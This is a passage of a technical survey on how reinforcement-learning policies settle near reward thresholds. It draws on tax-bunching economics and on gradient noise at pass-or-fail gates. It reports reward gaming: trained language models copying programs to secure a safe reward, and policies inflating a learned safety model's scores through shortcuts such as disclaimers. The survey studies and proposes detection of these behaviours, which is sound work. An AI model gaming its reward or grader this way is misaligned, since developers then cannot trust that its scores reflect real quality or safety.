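Ramasubramanian and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with what amounts to a zeroing gate. The model receives a slow C++ program and has to write a faster one. The reward is 0 if the new program fails any test and otherwise equals the speedup, so a program that runs three times as fast gets 3, and an exact copy of the original gets 1.

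Policies trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy. More than 98% of their programs passed the tests, and their average reward settled just below 1. The policy trained with TailRL wrote more programs that failed, but its average reward reached 2.92 and was still rising when training ended. GRPO and RLOO are meant to maximise average reward, and copying was far from the best available policy by that measure.

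The starting model's low success rate may explain why the policies turned to copying. About 74.4% of its outputs failed the tests, 23.5% passed but were no faster, and 2.1% passed and were faster. If every failing output was an attempt at a faster program, about one attempt in 36 succeeded. Because the gate gave failed attempts no reward, successful ones would have needed an average speedup of about 36 to match the certain reward of 1 for copying. The policies moved to copying, the safest way to pass, before they had learned to write faster programs reliably.

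This differs from the image task because the reward keeps rising on the passing side. The gating score takes only two values, so the policies couldn't settle slightly above a cutoff and instead settled on the easiest output that passes. The training method also mattered, since all three policies had the same gate but only two ended up copying.

### A speed penalty with a threshold

In both of these experiments the reward jumps. A study of a delivery drone used a penalty that starts at zero and grows, so that only its slope changes at the threshold. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in simulation to fly a quadrotor that picks up objects with a hook, carries them to a target and releases them. In the second stage of training, the policy lost

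$$0.3\,\lVert \max(0,\; v - 0.8)\rVert$$

at each step, where v is velocity in metres per second. Similar penalties applied to abrupt changes in the controls and to steep tilting. Flying faster brings the object to the target sooner, so speed has a benefit, and the policy should settle at 0.8 if a little more speed is worth less than the penalty.

On the real quadrotor, the average speed was 0.803 metres per second with the penalty and 1.097 without it. The average with the penalty was close to the threshold, but the quadrotor still spent 30.37% of the flight above 0.9, compared with 74.78% without the penalty. Its speed during the rest of the flight with the penalty must therefore have averaged less than 0.77. Jin and colleagues report that the quadrotor slows down to hook and release objects and accelerates in between, so its average could be close to 0.8 even if it spent little of the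 flight at that speed.

The penalty is also mild. Flying at 0.9 in a straight line lowers the reward by 0.03 per step, while moving the object from two metres to one metre from its target raises it by 0.38 per step. The policy may therefore sometimes have gained more from extra speed than it lost. The formula as printed also compares each component of the velocity with 0.8, so a quadrotor that moves diagonally can exceed 0.8 overall without a penalty. The experiment supports the claim that the penalty slowed the policy down, but it is poor evidence about where the speed settles, because it compares a single threshold against having no penalty.

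A second experiment, in simulation, is more informative on that point. Jin and colleagues trained policies only to hook the object and varied the threshold of the penalty on abrupt control changes. Policies with lower thresholds settled at smaller changes, while their task reward hardly differed. Behaviour changed with the threshold, as in the image task, but here the policy had a reason to keep the penalised quantity high.

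Another experiment removed the threshold, so every control change incurred a penalty. With the threshold, the policy learned the task at penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2. Without it, the policy learned only at 0.02, and training later became unstable even at that weight. At the larger weights, the policy hardly changed its controls and failed to hook the object. A threshold leaves a range in which the policy can act without a penalty, so the weight needed much less careful tuning.

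### Policies that stop inside a cost limit

Policies can also settle well away from a boundary even when a better policy lies closer to it, as policies trained with CRPO and ESPO did in the navigation experiment of Fan and colleagues. The task, SafetyPointGoal1 from the Safety-Gymnasium collection, rewards an agent for progress and tracks a separate cost, with a limit on the average cost per episode.

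Both methods treat the limit as something to satisfy. CRPO takes steps that raise the reward while the policy is within the limit and steps that lower the cost when it isn't. ESPO combines the two directions according to how far they conflict. Fan and colleagues' own method, which earned more reward, pushes the policy towards the limit from either side. Its update direction is approximately

$$g_r^{\perp} \;-\; \eta\,(J_c - d)\,\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert},$$

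where g_c is the direction that raises cost fastest, and g_r^⊥ is the part of the reward gradient that leaves cost unchanged. The number η sets the strength of the push. When the cost J_c is below the limit d, the second term raises the cost, and when J_c is above d, it lowers the cost.

Fan and colleagues present the results as curves, without final values for cost or reward, so it is unclear how much reward CRPO and ESPO gave up. It is also hard to tell why their policies stayed inside the limit. Fan and colleagues point out that a policy far inside a limit and one exactly on it both satisfy the constraint, so a method that checks only for violations doesn't determine how much of the allowance to use. Noisy cost estimates or a poor local optimum could also keep a policy inside, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The main measure of success is the absolute distance between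 cost and limit, which treats a small violation the same as an unused allowance of the same size. A developer who considers violations much worse might prefer one of the more cautious policies.

### Capping one objective before the next counts

Thresholded lexicographic learning, the ranked form of capping that the urban driving policy uses, is designed to settle at a threshold. Actions that reach the threshold on the first objective are treated as tied, and the next objective decides between them. According to *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022), Gábor and colleagues proposed the method, and Vamplew and colleagues later changed it so that the agent learns uncapped values and applies the cap only when choosing an action. Learning the capped values directly can bias the estimates badly, especially with neural networks.

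In Deep-Sea Treasure, a common test, a submarine collects one treasure per episode, and the more valuable treasures take more steps to reach. With a threshold on treasure value and speed as the second objective, the best policy goes to the nearest treasure that meets the threshold. A developer can therefore get a policy for each treasure by raising the threshold from run to run. Dornheim compared this approach with a weighted sum of value and speed, which found only the nearest and farthest treasures, whatever the weights, because the environment was built so that no weighted sum makes an intermediate treasure the best choice.

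The method works reliably only in a narrow set of problems. According to Dornheim, episodes must end after a finite number of steps, and any objective with a threshold must give its rewards only at the end of an episode. If rewards arrive earlier, the agent compares the threshold with future reward and ignores what it has already collected. An agent that needs 10 points and already has 8 would still look for actions worth 10 more.

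In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu found that the method can fail even when the first objective gives its reward only at the end. Their example is a small maze in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The outcome depends on whether the agent discounts later rewards.

Suppose the goal is worth 1, the threshold is also 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. Only an action that enters the goal immediately has a value of 1. An action that leaves the agent three steps away is worth 0.73, and one that leaves it four steps away is worth 0.66. Both values are below the threshold, so the agent maximises the first objective by taking the shortest route, crossing any bad tiles in its way. Without discounting, every action that keeps the goal reachable is worth 1, so these actions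 tie. The agent then chooses between them using the second objective, which it can satisfy by wandering among the safe tiles forever.

An intermediate threshold doesn't solve the problem. With discounting and a threshold of 0.6, every action that leaves the agent within four steps of the goal has the same capped value. The agent can stay in that region indefinitely because it never has a reason to enter the goal. In this form of threshold hugging, the policy meets the threshold at every step and still fails the task. This happens because the agent applies the threshold at each step to what it could still achieve, while the developer cares about what it has achieved by the end.

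Tercan and Prabhu's alternative applies the thresholds to whole episodes. It improves the most important objective still below its threshold, and adjusts the policy gradient to avoid harming objectives already satisfied. In a maze where the first objective was to limit penalties along the way, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did. The mazes were small, so these modest success rates suggest that training remains difficult even after the flaw in the rule is removed.

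Tercan and Prabhu also noticed that cautious updates usually push satisfied objectives further above their thresholds. This can leave a policy with a surplus on the first objective that it could have traded for progress on the second. They added an option that lets the policy use up this surplus, which improved performance in some cases. The surplus resembles the unused cost allowance in Fan and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, the researchers had to change the update explicitly to bring the policy closer to the threshold.

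### Score distributions from learned reward models

None of these experiments uses a hard gate on the output of a learned reward model, as Llama 2 does. The most informative evidence would be a plot of the gating score's distribution before and after training with such a gate, but no published study appears to contain one.

The closest evidence is a plot by Touvron and colleagues of safety scores on Meta's safety test set. It compares two versions of Llama 2-Chat trained by reinforcement learning, one with adversarial prompts and one without. Adding these prompts raised the scores overall and left fewer responses with scores near zero, while helpfulness scores on a separate test set stayed about the same. Because both versions had been through reinforcement learning, the plot doesn't compare a policy with its reference policy. It also covers the wrong kind of prompt, since any clustering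 near 0.15 would have to appear on prompts without a safety tag. Prompts that might draw unsafe responses carry the tag, and on those the Llama 2 rule doesn't reward settling near 0.15 and should produce a general shift upwards.

*BeaverTails* (2023) plots a learned cost model's scores for outputs from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, before and after Safe RLHF. Costs fell and helpfulness scores rose. The original paper on the method, *Safe RLHF* (2023), plots helpfulness against cost for responses to its evaluation prompts. But Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so even a policy exactly at the limit could have few individual responses near it. The fall in cost in these plots is compatible with a policy that stays close to the limit and with one that stays well below it.

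A useful test would be to train the same language model separately with at least two cutoffs and plot the gating scores of each trained policy on ordinary prompts. If scores peaked just above each cutoff and the reference policy's passing scores showed no such peak, the cutoff would be the likely cause. It would also help to score the same responses with a second safety model that wasn't used in training, because a policy can pass a learned gate by exploiting the scoring model's errors.

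## How economists measure bunching at tax notches, and what carries over to policies

Tax economists also need to estimate how much of a peak in incomes just below a threshold is caused by the threshold, since some people would have earned that amount anyway. Their methods also estimate how strongly people respond to the tax and how many stay above the threshold even though they would gain by moving below it.

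### Notches, kinks and the dominated region

In *Buenas notches*, Slemrod (2013) defines a tax notch as a jump in what a person owes after a tiny change in behavior. At a kink, the amount owed doesn't jump but starts to rise at a different rate.

Suppose people who earn up to 300,000 rupees pay 5% of their whole income in tax, and people who earn more pay 7.5% of their whole income. A person who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000. Earning one more rupee raises the tax by about 7,500, so the person keeps only about 277,500. To keep 285,000 again, the person has to earn 285,000/0.925, or 308,108. Anyone who earns between 300,000 and 308,108 would keep more money, and work less, by earning exactly 300,000. Economists call this range the dominated region.

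If the 7.5% applied only to the part of income above 300,000, the threshold would be a kink. A person who went from 300,000 to 301,000 would keep 925 of the extra 1,000 instead of 950, so earning more would always leave them with more money. Some people might still cut back to 300,000 because extra work pays slightly less, but someone whose work doesn't depend on the tax rate would not. At a notch, even that person has a reason to leave the dominated region. Of the reward rules described so far, a zeroing gate creates a notch, while capping and the drone's speed penalty create kinks.

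### From a gap in the distribution to an elasticity

Kleven and Waseem developed the standard method for notches in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), a study of income tax in Pakistan. Waseem also sets out the method in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), a thesis with a chapter based on their joint work. The method is designed to estimate the elasticity of income, which is the percentage by which people's income changes when the share they keep of each extra rupee changes by 1%.

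The first step is to estimate the counterfactual density, the distribution of incomes that would exist without the notch. Because it can't be observed, Waseem counts the taxpayers in each 500-rupee bin and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a range around the notch. Inside that range, the curve gives an estimate of how many people would have had each income. The excess mass B is how many more people are just below the notch than the curve predicts, and the missing mass M is how many fewer are above the notch.

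The lower end of the excluded range is easy to see because the peak below a notch is sharp. The gap above is more spread out, so economists find the upper end with a program that starts close to the notch and moves outwards, refitting the curve at each step, until M equals B. This assumes that the extra people below the notch all came from the gap above it.

The next step concerns the marginal buncher, the person who would have earned the most without the notch among those who move down to it. If z* is the notch, this person would have earned z* + Δz*, and is indifferent between z* and the best available income above it. To turn that indifference into an equation, Waseem assumes that a person with ability n and income z has utility

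$$u = z - T(z) - \frac{n}{1+1/e}\left(\frac{z}{n}\right)^{1+1/e},$$

where T(z) is the tax, e is the elasticity, and the last term is the burden of the work. Let x = Δz*/z* be the marginal buncher's move as a fraction of the notch income. Let δ be the rise in the tax rate divided by the share of income that people kept before it, which is 0.025/0.95 in the example. Setting the two utilities equal gives

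$$\frac{1}{1+x}-\frac{1}{1+1/e}\left(\frac{1}{1+x}\right)^{1+1/e}-\frac{1}{1+e}\,(1-\delta)^{1+e}=0.$$

The equation has no closed-form solution for e, but a computer can solve it numerically for any observed x. As e approaches zero, the marginal buncher's move shrinks toward its minimum, the width of the dominated region, which is 8,108 in the example.

In practice, many people remain in the dominated region. They may not know about the notch, or a fixed contract may prevent them from changing their hours. Economists call such obstacles frictions. The friction share a* is the number of people observed in the dominated region divided by the number the counterfactual curve predicts there. If the same share of people fails to respond throughout the gap, then

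$$B \approx h_0(z^*)\,(1-a^*)\,\Delta z^*,$$

where h₀ is the counterfactual density. Dividing the observed excess by 1 − a* therefore gives the excess that would exist without frictions.

At Pakistan's 300,000-rupee notch, a* was 0.682 and the estimated response without frictions was 27,500 rupees. The observed excess therefore equaled the number of people who, without the notch, would have earned up to about 8,700 rupees above it (27,500 × 0.318). Using the equation above, a response of 27,500 rupees gives an elasticity of 0.107. The marginal buncher would have earned 327,500 rupees without the notch. With the notch, their best income above it is about 326,600, which leaves them 17,100 more after tax than earning 300,000 would, but the extra work exactly offsets that gain.

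This estimate is probably too low. People further above the notch gain less by moving down to it, so the same obstacle stops more of them. The share measured in the dominated region therefore understates frictions elsewhere. Waseem adds a higher estimate based on the point where the observed distribution rejoins the counterfactual curve. That point depends on the most responsive people, so this estimate overstates the average response.

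### Large responses from small elasticities

Pakistan suits the method because its tax schedule for the self-employed had thirteen notches, and the data covered every personal income tax return filed from 2006 to 2009. The next table gives estimates for self-employed men at four notches, each raising the tax rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| Notch (rupees) | Width of dominated region | Share who stayed in it | Response without frictions | Elasticity |
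|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 8,108 | 68% | 27,500 to 36,000 | 0.107 to 0.188 |
| 400,000 | 11,111 | 71% | 29,500 to 42,000 | 0.065 to 0.171 |
| 500,000 | 14,286 | 51% | 30,500 to 40,000 | 0.062 to 0.079 |
| 600,000 | 17,647 | 86% | 31,500 to 35,500 | 0.025 to 0.035 |

The responses are 5% to 12% of income, but the elasticities they imply are small. With an elasticity of 0.107, a person who earns 327,500 rupees would reduce their income by only about 930 rupees if an ordinary tax on each extra rupee rose from 5% to 7.5%. The notch leads the same person to reduce it by 27,500 rupees. A large cluster at a notch is therefore weak evidence that people are sensitive to tax rates in general. The higher elasticities are also imprecise. At the 300,000 notch, for instance, the standard error is as large as the estimate of 0.188.

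Tax thresholds are usually round numbers, and people with poor records tend to report round incomes whether or not there is a threshold. The table leaves out anyone who reported an income that was an exact multiple of 1,000, which removed about 60% of the self-employed. For the full sample, Waseem estimated how much people favour round numbers from the peaks at round incomes where there is no notch.

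A 2008 reform provides a check on this approach. For wage earners, it effectively replaced each notch with kinks at higher incomes. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier draft of the joint paper, Kleven and Waseem (2012) found that the peaks at the old notches disappeared, except for a small one at 500,000 rupees, where a requirement to file a tax return still began. The new kinks produced little or no bunching, even though the tax on each extra rupee rose steeply there. This supports the assumption that incomes would be smoothly distributed without the notches.

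### When people can't hit their target

The method above assumes that frictions keep some people from moving and that everyone else reaches the notch precisely. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that everyone responds to the tax, but that each person can choose only from a scattered set of incomes. A freelancer, for example, can accept or refuse a job but can't do a third of it. The model's lumpiness parameter is the average gap between one available income and the next.

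Under this model, the excess below a notch spreads out because many people can only get near it. Some people who respond to the notch still end up in the dominated region because their other options are further away and worse. If an economist counts them as unresponsive and divides by 1 − a*, the correction is too large. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, the notch method overestimated the elasticity.

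The standard method for kinks had the opposite bias. With a true elasticity of 0.3, its estimates averaged 0.243 over 1,000 simulated datasets, and fewer than 10% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Part of the excess fell outside the excluded range and pulled up the fitted curve, so the peak looked smaller than it was. The new method's estimates averaged 0.307, and 95.3% of its intervals contained the true value. However, the simulated data came from the model that the new method relies on, so the comparison favours that method.

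Observed distributions can help show which friction is present. Unresponsive taxpayers produce a tight peak at the notch and a density that rises through the dominated region. Scattered options produce a peak with a tail below the notch and a U-shaped density above it. In South African tax data, Anagol and colleagues found spread-out peaks among small businesses. They estimated elasticities of 0.27 and 0.23 at the two upper kinks, where the standard method gave much lower values. At the lowest kink, firms behaved as though crossing it cost them about 340 rand ($24), although the tax doesn't jump there. Confusion about the rules could explain this, but such confusion has no direct counterpart in a policy, which learns from the rewards it receives and doesn't need a description of the rule.

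### A reward gate as a tax notch in reverse

These methods apply to a gated policy if the gating score stands in for income, and the reference policy's responses with a given score stand in for the people who would have earned a given income without the notch. Policies gather above a reward cutoff because crossing it earns reward, unlike taxpayers, who gather below a tax cutoff when crossing it loses them money. The tax equivalent of a reward cutoff is what Kleven and Waseem call a downward notch, where the tax falls at the cutoff and people move up to it from below.

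Because of this reversal, the friction estimate doesn't carry over to policies. A taxpayer leaves the dominated region by working less, which is appealing in itself, but a policy that crosses a reward cutoff from below has to give up other reward. In the running example without noise, where passing is worth 1 and each unit gained in gating score loses 0.2 of other reward, crossing is worthwhile from up to five units away. If each unit lost 10, crossing would be worthwhile only from within a tenth of a unit. No range of failing scores has to be empty under every trade-off, so failing responses alone don't show that training has failed. Similarly, Kleven and Waseem note that people with an elasticity of zero don't respond to a downward notch at all.

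The marginal buncher's condition carries over to the example without noise. The furthest point from which crossing is worthwhile is five units below the cutoff. An observer who could see that point and knew that the gain from crossing was 1 could divide 1 by 5 to find the loss of 0.2 per unit.

The counterfactual is much easier to get for a policy. An economist has to estimate a distribution that nobody can observe, but a developer can run the reference policy on the same prompts and score its responses. The developer doesn't have to fit a curve or exclude a range, which avoids the bias that Anagol and colleagues found. If the grader gives round scores such as 0.5 more often, the reference policy's scores will cluster there too.

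Despite these advantages, nobody appears to have applied a bunching estimator to a trained AI policy. *LLM Economist* (2025) is related, but it uses the economics of optimal income tax to design a tax for populations of simulated language-model agents, and does not measure how training responds to a gate.

### The ratio of trained to reference density

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests a simple diagnostic. What follows is a derivation from that formula, and it isn't an established test. If the reward depends on a response only through its gating score, dividing the trained density by the reference density gives

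$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}=\frac{e^{R(s)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the trained probabilities add up to one. The shape of the reference distribution cancels out. Plotted against the gating score, the ratio is flat wherever the reward is flat, falls where the reward falls and rises where it rises.

In the running example, the reference policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution and the cutoff is 1.5. Responses below the cutoff get a reward of 0, and a response exactly at the cutoff gets 1. The next table gives the ratio for the reward rules compared earlier.

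| Reward above the cutoff | β | Just below 1.5 | Just above 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1/3 | 0.44 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Falls by 0.2 per unit | 1/3 | 0.50 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Rises by 0.2 per unit | 1/3 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Falls by 0.2 per unit | 1/15 | under 0.0001 | 36.3 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

A histogram of passing scores would look crowded near the cutoff in the first three rows, but the ratio distinguishes the cases. If the ratio is flat above the cutoff, training has only changed the balance between passing and failing responses. If it is highest at the cutoff and then falls, training has also favored responses that score close to the cutoff. In the last row, this effect is so strong that responses that score 3 are less common after training than before, even though they pass.

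Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by β gives the reward up to a constant. In the second row, the ratio falls from 7.5 to 4.1 between scores of 2 and 3, so its logarithm falls by 0.6. Multiplying by a β of one third gives a loss of 0.2 per unit of score. A developer knows the reward rule but often doesn't know how much of one score the policy has to give up to raise another, so this slope is the unknown to estimate, as the elasticity is for economists. When responses with the same gating score receive different rewards, the calculation gives a weighted average of those rewards, with the most weight on the best-rewarded responses.

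When the ratio falls as scores rise above the cutoff, the preference for low scores comes from the reward being gated, and the gate discourages the policy from following that preference below the cutoff. Suppose a developer trains a second policy from the same reference policy with the same reward but no gate. Under a zeroing gate, both optimal policies multiply the probability of each passing response by exp(r/β) before rescaling, so the ratio between the two policies is constant above the cutoff. In the example with the falling reward and β at one third, every passing response is about 30 times as likely with the gate as without it.

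Estimating the ratio requires many samples at scores the reference policy rarely reaches. Out of 10,000 reference responses in the example, about 440 score between 1.5 and 2, about 165 between 2 and 2.5, and only 13 or 14 above 3. With 10,000 samples from each policy, the drop in the second row's ratio from the 1.5–2 bin to the 2–2.5 bin would be about three standard errors, enough to distinguish it from a flat ratio. The ratio above 3 would be too noisy to use.

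The diagnostic also assumes that training can make a response scoring 1.51 more likely without doing the same for one scoring 1.49. Training can't do this if the policy controls only its average score. Anagol and colleagues point to marathon times as a similar case. Runners care about finishing in under four hours, but each gets one finishing time and can't choose among several. In their model, a single random draw of this kind produces a density with no jump at the cutoff.

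In the earlier example with noise of 0.5, the average moves from one unit below the cutoff to 0.83 above it. The ratio of the new normal density to the old one is 1.9 at the cutoff and about 72 at half a unit above it, and it keeps rising. The policy has stopped at its safety margin and gets no extra reward for a higher score, but a plot of the ratio makes it look as if higher scores earn more. When the ratio passes through the cutoff smoothly, without a jump, its slope reflects how the whole distribution has shifted, and a developer shouldn't use it to infer the reward.

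### One policy and many prompts

A tax notch affects many people who choose separately, and those nearest to it gain the most from moving, whereas a single policy produces every response in the histogram. In the flat-reward example with β at one third, an economist who assumed the added passes came from the nearest failing scores would expect a gap from 1.5 down to about −0.2. The trained policy instead keeps 44% of the reference density at every failing score, so there is no gap and no marginal buncher.

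The set of prompts is the closest thing to a population. The reference policy passes more often on some prompts than on others, so pooling them can make the ratio misleading. Suppose half the prompts are like the one in the example, and on the other half the reference scores average 2 instead of 0. With a flat reward and β at one third, the ratio is 8.8 at every passing score on the hard prompts and 1.4 on the easy ones. Responses just above the cutoff come from both groups, but those with high scores come almost entirely from the easy one. The pooled ratio therefore falls from 3.4 just above the cutoff to 1.5 at a score of 3, which looks like a preference for scores just above the cutoff. A developer can avoid this error by computing the ratio separately for each prompt, or for groups of prompts with similar reference scores.

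### A KL penalty is part of the objective

The KL penalty differs from a friction, although both reduce the response to a cutoff. A taxpayer in the dominated region would be better off elsewhere, and such mistakes can become less common over time. Among self-employed people who filed returns every year, Waseem found that the share in dominated regions fell from 2.5% in 2006 to 1.8% in 2009. The KL penalty, by contrast, is part of the objective that the policy maximises. In the flat-reward example, 41% of responses fail at the optimum, so more training would not reduce that share.

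The counterpart of a friction is whatever keeps training from reaching its optimum, such as too few updates or responses that the policy never samples. The density ratio roughly measures its effect. At the optimum in the flat-reward example, β times the logarithm of the jump in the ratio equals 1, the full value of passing. Suppose training stops at a 30% pass rate, having only reweighted passing against failing responses. The ratio is then 4.5 above the cutoff and 0.75 below it, a sixfold jump. The same calculation gives 0.60, so the policy has responded as if passing were worth 0.60 instead of 1. This comparison is useful only when β is known and above zero, so it doesn't apply to the training setups that omit the penalty.

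### Inflated scores and misreported incomes

A histogram of reported incomes can't show whether taxpayers earned less or only reported less, just as a histogram of gating scores can't show whether a policy's responses improved or only its scores did. Economists have found several ways to distinguish real changes in income from changes in reporting.

One way to tell real responses from misreporting is to check an independent record. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income that wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, which are harder to falsify. Bunching in the employers' figures was about two-thirds as large as bunching in taxable income, so they concluded that most of the response was real. For a policy, the independent record would be scores from the second safety model suggested earlier, which training never used.

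The comparison has the same weakness in both settings. A person with other income can have taxable income exactly at the notch even when the employer's figure is well away from it, so the two-thirds is probably an underestimate. Similarly, two safety models rarely give the same response the same score, so a real cluster just above one model's cutoff would be spread out in the other's scores. A better test is whether the trained policy's passing responses score as well on the second model as the reference policy's do. Even then, if both models miss the same problems, the improvement would look real when it isn't.

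Another approach uses a threshold that gives honest taxpayers almost no reason to change their behaviour. In another chapter, Waseem studies Pakistani companies that owed the larger of 35% of their profit and 0.5% of their turnover. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover, which creates a kink. Overstating costs reduces a tax on profit but not a tax on turnover, so the incentive to misreport changes sharply at the kink, while the incentive to produce barely changes.

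Companies nevertheless bunched heavily at 1.43%. Changes in production alone could explain this only if the elasticity of output were 133, far beyond any plausible value. Misreporting explains it if companies subject to the profit tax hid income worth up to two-thirds of the profit they declared. In 2008 the government suspended the turnover tax, and the bunching disappeared.

A developer could design a similar test for a reward gate. Suppose a safety model is known to score responses higher when they open with a disclaimer, even though the disclaimer doesn't affect safety. The developer could train one policy with the original gate and another with a gate that removes disclaimers before scoring. The cutoff and the reward for real safety would stay nearly the same, but the shortcut would no longer work. If the cluster above the cutoff shrank, the reduction would show how much of it came from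 disclaimers. This test covers only shortcuts the developer already knows about, whereas the tax kink captures any overstatement of costs.

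## Why gradients near a step reward are weak and noisy

A pass-or-fail reward is flat on both sides of the cutoff, but gradient training can still learn from it because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward. Far from the cutoff, however, a small change in the policy hardly changes how often it passes, and training has to estimate that small effect from a limited number of samples.

### The policy gradient leaves the reward alone

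The expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. A change in the model's parameters alters the probabilities, but the reward of any given response stays the same. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

in which R is only a weight. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, rely on this to train a model that makes slide presentations. Their reward includes yes-or-no checks and a language model's judgements, and they have no derivative for either.

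If passing is worth 1 and failing 0, the expected reward is the pass rate p, so the policy gradient is the gradient of p. The pass rate usually changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, even though the reward jumps at the threshold. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, 2019) prove that for common kinds of random policy, including normal and softmax policies, the expected reward is a smooth function of the parameters whenever the reward is bounded.

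In the earlier example with normal noise of standard deviation σ, if the average score m is a distance d below the cutoff, raising it slightly raises the pass rate at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial m}=\frac{\varphi(d/\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.5, this gradient is 0.80 at the cutoff and 0.11 one unit below it. With σ = 0.1, it is 4.0 at the cutoff and less than 10⁻²⁰ one unit below it.

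At a fixed distance d from the cutoff, the gradient is largest when σ = d. A policy one unit below the cutoff therefore gets its strongest gradient, 0.24, at σ = 1. A policy above the cutoff earns more reward on average by varying its outputs less, but doing the same below the cutoff can remove nearly all of the gradient.

Low noise also makes the gradient change more abruptly. In this example, the gradient's maximum rate of change is proportional to 1/σ², so it is 25 times as large at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.5. In the analysis by Papini and colleagues, the step size with the best guaranteed improvement is inversely proportional to a bound on this rate of change. A policy with little noise thus has a strong gradient only in a narrow range around the cutoff, and needs small steps there.

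### Small gradients and noisy estimates

A gradient can be small even when it is calculated exactly, and estimating it from samples can add noise whatever its size. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* describes the standard estimator, which averages reward times ∇log π over samples, as unbiased under general conditions but prone to high variance.

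The next table shows both effects for σ = 0.5. Its last column gives the number of responses needed to make the gradient twice the standard error of its estimate, if training subtracts the exact pass rate as a baseline.

| Average score below the cutoff | Pass rate | Gradient | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.48 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 168 |
| 1.5 | 0.13% | 0.009 | about 3,000 |
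| 2.0 | 0.003% | 0.0003 | about 127,000 |

The gradient shrinks by a factor of about 3,000 from the first row to the last, but the standard deviation of a single-response estimate shrinks by a factor of only 13, so the noise becomes much larger relative to the gradient. A higher learning rate doesn't change this ratio because it magnifies both equally. More samples reduce the noise but leave the gradient as small as before.

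Subtracting the pass rate as a baseline helps mainly near the cutoff. It reduces the number of responses needed from 9 to 3 at the cutoff, but only from 176 to 168 one unit below. When nearly every response fails, the pass rate is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little.

### The variance that a gate adds

If p is the pass rate, a reward of 0 or 1 has mean p. Its mean square is also p, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the responses pass. At a pass rate of 2% it is about 0.02.

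When a gate switches a second reward on or off, the second reward's own variation adds to this. Let μ₁ and v₁ be the mean and variance of the combined reward among passing responses, and μ₀ and v₀ the same quantities among failing ones. Splitting the variance into the part within each group and the part between them gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=p\,v_1+(1-p)\,v_0+p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2.$$

The last term is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in average reward between passing and failing responses. If the combined reward is constant on each side of the threshold, this difference is the size of the jump. Under a zeroing gate, μ₀ and v₀ are both zero.

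Suppose an agent produces valid files 90% of the time, and the rubric scores of valid files average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rubric scores then contribute 0.009 to the variance in reward, and the validity gate contributes 0.044. Most of the variation in reward therefore comes from whether the file is valid, even though most files are.

In GRPO, an invalid file in a group reduces the influence of the rubric on the valid files' advantages. If all eight files in a group are valid and their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, two files whose rubric scores differ by 0.1 have advantages that differ by about 1. If one of the eight is invalid, the standard deviation rises to about 0.25, and the same two files' advantages differ by only 0.4.

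Part of the variance from the gate is signal, because it reflects which responses pass. But a gate also magnifies the grader's errors near the cutoff. In Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's slide-making system, the scores that depend on a language model have noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging them with nearly noiseless checks reduces the noise in the total to about 0.03.

A pass-or-fail gate on that total would undo the reduction for borderline responses. A presentation with a true score 0.01 above the cutoff would fail in 37% of gradings, so its reward would have a standard deviation of 0.48, sixteen times that of the noise in the score. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also used groups of two, in which normalisation turns any difference in reward, even one caused entirely by noise, into advantages of 1 and −1.

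### Tied groups in GRPO

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards all tie, because standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. With independent pass-or-fail rewards, a group of G responses ties with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | Tied groups of 4 | Tied groups of 8 | Tied groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
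| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

When passes are rare, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G times p, according to *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Doubling the group size then nearly doubles the share of groups that carry a signal, but also doubles the number of responses the model must generate.

If one response in a group of eight passes, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the pass gets a large advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Some implementations divide by one less than the group size when they calculate the variance, as in the earlier example with four responses, which gives the pass 2.47 here. At a pass rate of 2%, training therefore consists of long stretches without any signal and occasional strong updates towards whichever response happened to pass.

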